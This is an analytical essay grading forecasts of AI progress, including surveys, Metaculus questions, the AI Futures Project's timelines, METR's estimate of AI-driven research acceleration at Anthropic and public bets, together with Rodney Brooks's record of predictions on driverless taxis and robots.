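These errors are only partly independent, because the XPT, LEAP and mathematics forecasts all missed the same acceleration in language models, and many of the same experts read the same news. Together they are strong evidence that people underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that people will underestimate it from 2026 to 2029, particularly now that forecasters have seen the record and raised their forecasts.

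Most forecasters were right that AI would have only small effects on employment and total output by now. Todd agreed in 2025, writing that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds no large effect on either by October 2026. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so they underestimated this too, but by less than two percentage points.

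This success is compatible with the large misses on revenue. At $100 billion a year, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic equals about a third of 1% of US output, so it could double without showing up clearly in national statistics. The forecast was also easy, because employment and output rarely change much in 18 months. LEAP's median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, roughly four times the level when the panel answered. That forecast will be a much harder test of whether forecasters understand how quickly people adopt AI.

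## Forecasts of general intelligence by 2029

In late 2026, published forecasts of general intelligence ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Forecasters disagree about the speed of progress, and they are also predicting different events, from an AI that could replace a company's programmers to machines that could do every human job.

### The forecasts side by side

The longest series comes from the AI Impacts surveys of researchers. Portfolio lists the years by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Grace and colleagues put the 2022 figure at 2060. The forecast therefore moved only one or two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 12 or 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first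 after ChatGPT's release.

The chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2029 can be estimated from the 2023 survey, but not from a median of 2042 alone. Survey respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between the two gives about 14% by 2029. For the automation of every occupation, their forecast didn't reach 10% until 2037.

Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited to the 2024 survey replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for researchers. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

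LEAP's experts gave a later date in spring 2026, under the strict definition that requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, or half of 80%.

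Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, which Sarma and colleagues call "weak" and "strong" AGI. For the weak version, a single system must pass a Turing test (a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell it from a person), do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and explore all of an old video game. For the strong version, the system must pass a tougher, two-hour Turing test, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car using a robot. In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strong version.

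The nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
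- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closest to the usual meaning of AGI.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave separate forecasts for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much.

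| Forecast | Event | 50% date | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | about 14% (2023 survey) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | below 10% (2023 survey) |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | below 40% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weak AGI | August 2028 | above 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Strong AGI | October 2032 | below 50% |
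| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | about 85% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | about 60% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | about 50% |
| AI Futures group, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | above 50% |
| AI Futures group, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | around the end of 2027 | more than 35–65%, the range for 2027 alone |

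Sceptics seldom give probabilities. At the end of 2025 Gary Marcus forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models alone can't reach human-level intelligence, but that claim has no date. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take years and perhaps a decade. That points to about 2034 at the latest, so despite his scepticism about language models, his forecast was at least eight years earlier than the median of the researchers surveyed two months later.

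### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures model uses the growth rate of a measurable quantity to estimate when it will reach the level a milestone requires. The first version used METR's time horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median assumptions were that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year and that the horizon was doubling every four months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The horizon was about an hour and a half that month. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes a little over ten doublings, which at a constant pace gives a date three and a half years later, in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid-2028, because the model allows for shorter doubling times as AI begins to speed up AI research.

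The group came to distrust this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and forecasters disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. In August it added two other measures, company revenue and "coding uplift", and it prefers uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI lets software engineers work twice as fast, and an uplift of 1 means that it makes no difference. The group therefore subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

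> months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The date depends on uncertain inputs. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who find AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027 if the present uplift is 2.

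Those surveys put uplift at 4 in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to run.

In the full model, each author enters a range for every input, and the model simulates many futures in which better AI speeds up research and so produces better AI sooner. The authors then adjust the results by hand. Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

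In August all three measures gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. They admitted that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Because the same people chose the inputs for all three measures, the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would have been.

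### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

The median dates for an Automated Coder then moved earlier twice:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
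|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the main reason was new data. METR had revised its test and new models had kept to the faster trend, so both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from five and a half months. But Kokotajlo also changed the target, though no measurement required him to. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

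The largest change came in November, when Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Three months earlier, he had given January 2030 for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. The group was responding mainly to a report about one company.

### METR's estimate

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

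METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

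That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the lower result. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

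METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't causing the current acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. In quick Slack polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

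Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining evidence was also hard to interpret, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the METR team.

The AI Futures group combined METR's two figures to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is four-fifths of a doubling counted multiplicatively. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

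This surprise depends heavily on METR's central figure. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of the range METR thought plausible, the same calculation would put AI's share at about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose private estimates the group had used in August, had expected for 2026.

The group used the estimate to make several new forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. It forecast between July and September 2027 by extending recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments. It forecast late 2027 by extending Anthropic's own figures on how much research its models do, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their productivity.

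The earliest date came from the existing model. The group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and their median date was February 2027. This method is sound when the model is roughly right, but more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations failed to match the evidence, which suggests that the model may be wrong. The group looked for a fault and reached no strong conclusion. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because most of the first set of futures had faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

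### The replies

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could speed up other developers. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress, though it also had a reason to appear careful.

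In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He pointed out that the public models alone could still fit steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but only people inside the company can examine them.

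In a later post, thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warned that some people were overreacting. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the AI Futures group is modest. The group differs much more from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, both on the date and on how fast AI would advance afterwards. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI. The AI Futures group thinks AI could go from doing all AI research to doing all white-collar work within months.

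### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly compared events with its AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026 it put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and in August at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted. It judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", accurate, but not the section on mid-2026, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The worst numerical error was about the public's attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group chose to measure it.

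The overall percentage hid a large shortfall in how much AI was speeding up research, which is the quantity that drives the scenario. By the group's estimate, earlier in 2026 AI was providing only 17% of the speed-up that the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had done more to keep the average up. In November the group concluded from METR's report that the speed-up was now five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that change must reflect real progress, but its size over only a few months also shows that nobody measures the speed-up well.

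AI 2027 presents its scenario as a "best guess" at how events might unfold, not as a median date, though many readers take it as a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, so a best-guess scenario would have the event happen then. Yet the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't happen that year, and the median is the end of 2029.

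This gap is typical of AI forecasts, because an event can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. AI 2027 had the same gap when it came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

A detailed scenario is also less likely than any of its parts. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. A good grade should therefore measure how far off each part was, as the group's does. For planning for 2029, the authors' probability distributions are more useful than the scenario.

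### Ninety-five older predictions

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the early dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala extracted 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection of 257 statements about AI. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years after they were made, and those that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. They found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them.

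Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts later discovered that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. The published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. That column would have classified an AI researcher who presented a model as a non-expert, and could have classified a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion as an expert.

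The correction removes the evidence that experts knew no more than others, but doesn't show that they knew more. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. That may be because they understood the subject better, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

The clustering doesn't depend on the faulty column, and it still deserves attention. The 2024 survey's HLMI date was 18 years away, within the range that forecasters favoured long before they had good reason to. The newest forecasts may have other flaws, but forecasters are not simply repeating "in about twenty years". The surveys' estimates started at 45 years and fell into that range, and Sarma and colleagues note that the Metaculus dates fell even further, from 50 years away to about five.

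### Public commitments

Several people have made claims precise enough, or nearly precise enough, for someone to check by the end of 2029:

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI surpasses any single human | end of 2025 | wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | wrong |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find "novel insights" | end of 2026 | right |
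| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | early 2027 | open |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | end of 2027 | open |
| Miles Brundage, against Gary Marcus | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks | end of 2027 | open |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI | January 2029 | open |
| Ray Kurzweil, against Mitchell Kapor | A computer passes a strict Turing test | end of 2029 | open |

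Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass "any single human" by the end of 2025, but a stronger version of his forecast spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, for example, reports him as saying that it would happen. He set no criteria, but AI did not meet any reasonable ones. At the end of 2025, the best AI system METR had tested completed only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Musk had made a similar mistake in July 2020, when he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He also put the chance that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

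Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In mid-2026, Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. If that was the share at a leading AI company, the forecast was plainly wrong for software in general in September 2025, when the six months ended. It was right about the direction, and it would have looked good if it had allowed two years.

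Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The mathematical proofs of 2026 made this prediction correct, although Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction was also easy, because a month earlier Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices, which a generous judge could already have called a novel insight.

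The next deadline is for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. The term comes from an essay by Amodei, which describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to prove wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better to name intermediate milestones too. METR's report doesn't yet show whether the prediction will come true. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

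Company leaders disagree about general intelligence. Gizmodo quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calling the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce describing the excitement about AGI as "hypnosis". These remarks can't be proved wrong because they don't include a forecast date.

The two bets have better terms. Marcus and Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks at the end of 2024. They include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The recent work in Lean makes the proof task look achievable by the deadline. Three others call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so the outcome may well depend on whether a panel thinks an AI's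 novel deserves a Pulitzer. Brundage needs eight tasks to win, so he would lose if judges rejected all three of these, even if AI could do the other seven.

Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, forecast in 1999 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2002 Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that by 2029 "no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test." Three judges will each hold two-hour text interviews with one computer and three people. Kurzweil wins if the computer convinces at least two judges that it is human and ranks at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

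Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Those conversations lasted five minutes, far too short to settle Kurzweil's bet, which gives judges two hours. In that time a judge can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, or notice that the other party knows too much. Somebody also has to build a system that can pretend to be a person for that long. Companies have little commercial reason to do so, and Kurzweil could therefore be right about what AI can do in 2029 and still lose because nobody entered a suitable machine.

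### Can anyone calibrate a forecast of AGI?

A common objection is that AGI forecasts can't be calibrated because AGI hasn't happened. Strictly speaking, this is correct, since calibration needs many events and the first arrival of AGI is a single event. Sarma and colleagues make a milder version of the point, listing a lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Missed dates still provide evidence about forecasters' accuracy. A forecaster who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 scores poorly on that forecast, while one who gave it 2% scores well. The results so far favour forecasters with later dates, but this is necessarily true for any event that hasn't happened yet.

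Forecasts of milestones are more informative because there are many of them. The AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR later estimated. If METR was right, the model's logarithmic penalty is more than 3.2, and the same model produces the dates for an Automated Coder. When a model forecasts many quantities, events it gave a 4% chance will sometimes happen, so one such miss doesn't discredit it, but a second or third would.

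Forecasts of when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time can also be tested soon. LEAP's median expert expects this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Kokotajlo's April assumptions imply about February 2027, since going from an hour and a half to eight hours takes fewer than two and a half doublings. At least one of these forecasts will probably look badly wrong by the end of 2027.

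Accurate forecasts of AI milestones don't establish when general intelligence will arrive. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete is little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers. It also took the trend as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but faster growth since then has weakened that reading. The main argument still holds, because even correct forecasts of task length leave open how long the tasks must be before AI can run a research laboratory.

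The revisions show that past forecasts were too slow. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in every new survey, and the AI Futures dates moved earlier three times in 2026. But this doesn't show that the new forecasts are also too slow. The recent revisions aren't independent confirmations either, because many forecasters changed their dates in response to the same METR report.

When two forecasters give similar probabilities, a single outcome will provide little evidence about which of them is better. Suppose one gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027 and another gives 40%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the second by only 1.5 to 1. An outcome can provide much stronger evidence when the forecasts are further apart. If a third forecaster gives 5% and the system does arrive, the evidence favours the first over the third by 12 to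 1.

The AI Futures forecast may not have a clear outcome. It applies only if nobody slows development substantially, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. If companies slow down and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the group could fairly say that its condition failed, and critics could reply that the slowdown was too small to matter. The milestone would also appear first inside a company, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that outsiders might have to take the company's word for it. The group could avoid both disputes by stating now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast and who will judge whether the system exists.

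## Forecasts of robots and self-driving cars

The dates given in many forecasts of robots and self-driving cars have already passed, so these forecasts are easier to judge than those of general intelligence. Rodney Brooks has kept the most detailed record. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions, one on cars, one on robotics and AI, and one on spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050.

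Brooks first considered how much of each technology already existed. He classed electric cars as easy because factories have made brakes, wipers and steering systems for a century. He classed the hyperloop, which would carry passengers in capsules through sealed tubes, as hard because almost everything in it needed a new design. He thought technologies that worked only as prototypes were a long way off, and those nobody had shown in a laboratory were much further away.

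Even this cautious method can predict dates that are too early. Brooks applied it to IPv6, a new system of internet addresses that engineers had defined by 1996. The method would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but in 2014 the old system still carried 99% of internet traffic.

### What he predicted

In July 2026 Brooks closed every prediction dated before 2030, although seven of them still had between five and 17 months to run. He marked six of the seven as right. The seventh, that tourists would be making regular sub-orbital flights by 2026, he marked as too optimistic. These are his main predictions about cars and robots:

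| Event | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | not before 2025 | Waymo in 5 at the end of 2025, with 5 more planned for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | settled early as right |
| Driverless taxi that stops wherever the passenger likes | not before 2032 | disputed |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | not before 2027 | below 8.5% in 2025; settled early as right |
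| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | not before 2028 | settled early as right |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | no plausible demonstration; second date settled early as right |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | demonstration not before 2026, on sale not before 2030 | no demonstration |
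| Dexterous robot hands generally available | between 2030 and 2040 | slow progress |

Most of the early decisions are safe. For example, a delivery robot that nobody has plausibly demonstrated won't be in regular use within 17 months. The fifty-city prediction was the riskiest to close early because the outcome depends on one company's plans. Brooks reasoned that Waymo couldn't go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. He is very probably right, but he could have waited to close the prediction without losing anything.

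### How hard were the predictions?

Brooks's 2018 tables contain 53 time limits: 36 are "no earlier than" dates, ten are "by" dates, six are "not in my lifetime" and one is a bare year. If nothing in the tables had ever happened, he would have been right about 42 of the 53.

The imbalance is even greater for cars and robots, where only two entries are predictions that something physical will exist by a given year: a city district closed to human drivers by 2031, and dexterous hands by 2040. Both are still open, so his record can't yet show how well he predicts when a machine will come into use.

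Brooks has settled 13 "no earlier than" claims about cars and robots, counting those he settled early, and none appears to have failed. But if "driverless" means no human help at all, as he insisted for years, someone who had said "not before 2030" about all 13 would have done just as well so far.

Some of the 13 events didn't happen because nobody tried to make them happen. Brooks had expected special motorway lanes for driverless cars, and garages closed to people where cars would park themselves. He thought both were achievable within a few years, and a US consortium had worked on automated highways in 1997. Companies instead tried to build cars that could drive anywhere. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for these predictions. He deserves a little, because a forecast of deployment is partly a forecast of what people will choose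 to build. But he guessed wrong about that choice, and the mistake didn't count against him because he had predicted only that the events would happen "no earlier than" a given date.

Brooks's best two-sided forecast was that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. Large language models fit this description well, and the paper behind them appeared in 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and that he was lucky with the date.

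### Was he "a little too optimistic"?

Brooks (2026) reaches that overall verdict in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. It sounds odd from someone whose predictions were mostly right, but he treats his "no earlier than" dates partly as estimates of when things will happen. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for home robots, 2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one, were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. A lack of progress can't make a "no earlier than 2030" claim false, so the dates could be in danger only as estimates of when the robots will arrive.

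If the dates are rough estimates of arrival, some are off by more than "a little." Brooks now expects robots for the elderly to come much later than 2028. The electric-car date is also a clear miss. Electric cars made up 1.7% of US car sales in 2020 and, despite rapid growth, still under 8.5% in 2025. The highest quarterly share, 10.5%, came just before a federal tax credit ended, when buyers had a reason to hurry. Reaching 30% would take almost two more doublings of the annual share.

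His taxi forecast, by contrast, was much too pessimistic. By January 2025 he could use a Waymo service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like" the one he had said would not arrive before 2032. "A little too optimistic" therefore averages large errors in opposite directions, so it cannot be used to judge his forecast for any one product.

Brooks has also made at least one forecast outside the tables that has held up badly. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, January 2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". The warning has no date, so it can't be marked wrong, but investment in AI was still booming a year later.

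### What counts as driverless

Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks refused for years to call the cars driverless because remote staff help them. Critics accuse him of tightening the definition to protect his predictions.

The 2018 post doesn't define "driverless". A year later, Brooks (2019) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard* that there must be no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". Every service still had a safety driver on board at that time, so he had no failed forecast to defend yet.

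In October 2020 Waymo opened a service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with no one in the driving seat. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, rejected it because the cars had "remote overseers". Watching a car and advising it is not the same as operating it, and the 2019 rule had mentioned only operating, so the critics are right that he went further than the rule.

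Brooks defined flying cars more carefully. The 2018 post required a vehicle that could drive anywhere a car can and that someone without a pilot's licence could fly after a few hours of training. Companies now use "flying car" for small electric helicopters without wheels, which Brooks can exclude under his original definition.

He argues in his defence that the remote staff do work a driver would otherwise do. He describes three groups at Waymo: customer agents, people who send the cars instructions such as "ignore the lack of a green signal", and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers left open. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because nobody had to pay a driver, and every helper reduces that saving.

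Critics reply that help is rare, citing California figures that show Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. But a disengagement is a return to full manual control, so the figures leave out remote advice. Brooks reports a belief that the cars request advice every few miles. The companies don't publish the rate of these requests, so neither side can show how independent the cars are.

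In July 2026 he relaxed the rule for the fifty-city prediction to allow remote helpers, but not a safety driver in either front seat. The change made the prediction easier to prove wrong.

The looser rule also makes some of Brooks's older dates look better. Under it, the first driverless taxi service in a major city arrived in San Francisco in 2023, one year after his earliest date of 2022. Service in ten cities should follow in 2026, one year after his earliest date of 2025. Those are good forecasts, and "not before 2030" would have been wrong for both. Brooks insisted on the strict meaning for a long time, and so gave up the best evidence of his skill.

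By the same rule, his 2032 prediction is probably wrong by about eight years. His one remaining good argument is that he specified arbitrary stops, while Waymo chooses where to pick people up and often where to drop them off. At the end of July 2026, one of its cars left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. A judge could reasonably accept that argument, but the case is close because most of what he described had arrived.

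Critics make a similar complaint about Brooks's prediction on home robots. He excludes small four-legged robots partly because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful besides scramble about, but the original wording requires only a robot that can get around the home. A better reason to exclude them would be that they slip and can't open unfamiliar doors, which limits how well they get around.

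Brooks's date for the first driverless taxi service was 2022 in his original predictions and in the 2019 and 2021 reviews, but the 2022 review and later ones list it as 2021. He says he has never changed the predictions, except to correct a typing mistake. The different date is probably a copying error, and it didn't affect the grade.

### What companies promised

Brooks's forecasts look much better than the car industry's. In 2017 he copied a list of industry leaders' predictions of when they would have self-driving cars. The list has between 20 and 23 entries, depending on which of his reviews is used. By January 2026, the dates of 18 had passed, and he judged that none of the promised events had happened, even late. He defines "driverless" strictly, which favors that conclusion, but most of the predictions would be late even by a looser definition.

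Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has made the best-known promises. Brooks gives these dates and outcomes:

| What Musk announced | When | Promised for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | none at the end of 2020 or 2021 |
| "Level 5" autonomy, with no limits on place or weather | July 2020 | 2020 | no company claimed it by January 2026 |
| Full autonomy | December 2020 | 2021 | not achieved |
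| Robotaxis in six more cities | 2025 | end of 2025 | operating in none of them |
| 500 robotaxis in Austin | October 2025 | end of 2025 | target cut in November to about 60 |

Brooks is hostile to Tesla's robotaxi promises. In 2019, he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020. But the promises are specific enough that his hostility hardly affects the grades. The promise about six cities is the weakest entry, since Musk was saying what he wanted to do.

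None of the promised events has happened, so we can calculate only a minimum for the average delay. In July 2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. By then, the three promises from 2019 and 2020 were at least 5.5, 5.5 and 4.5 years late, an average of just over five years. They are three versions of the same promise, so they count as one long delay.

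Other companies have kept their dates. Waymo said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. Waymo was expanding a service that already worked in other cities, whereas Musk was announcing one that didn't exist. Adjusting every company's forecasts by the same factor would therefore make Waymo's dates too late and might still leave Tesla's too early.

### Forecasts for 2030 and after

At the end of 2025, Waymo operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Amazon's Zoox had small services in San Francisco and Las Vegas, so the two companies covered six US cities. Waymo plans to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and in July Brooks expected it to succeed.

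LEAP's median expert expects autonomous vehicles to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The forecast doesn't cover private cars.

To reach that level, the share has to slightly more than double every year for six years. At a steady growth rate, it would be about 1.1% at the end of 2026 and just under 10% at the end of 2029, so forecasters can start checking the prediction long before 2030. Members of the public expected 12%, which would still require growth of 88% a year.

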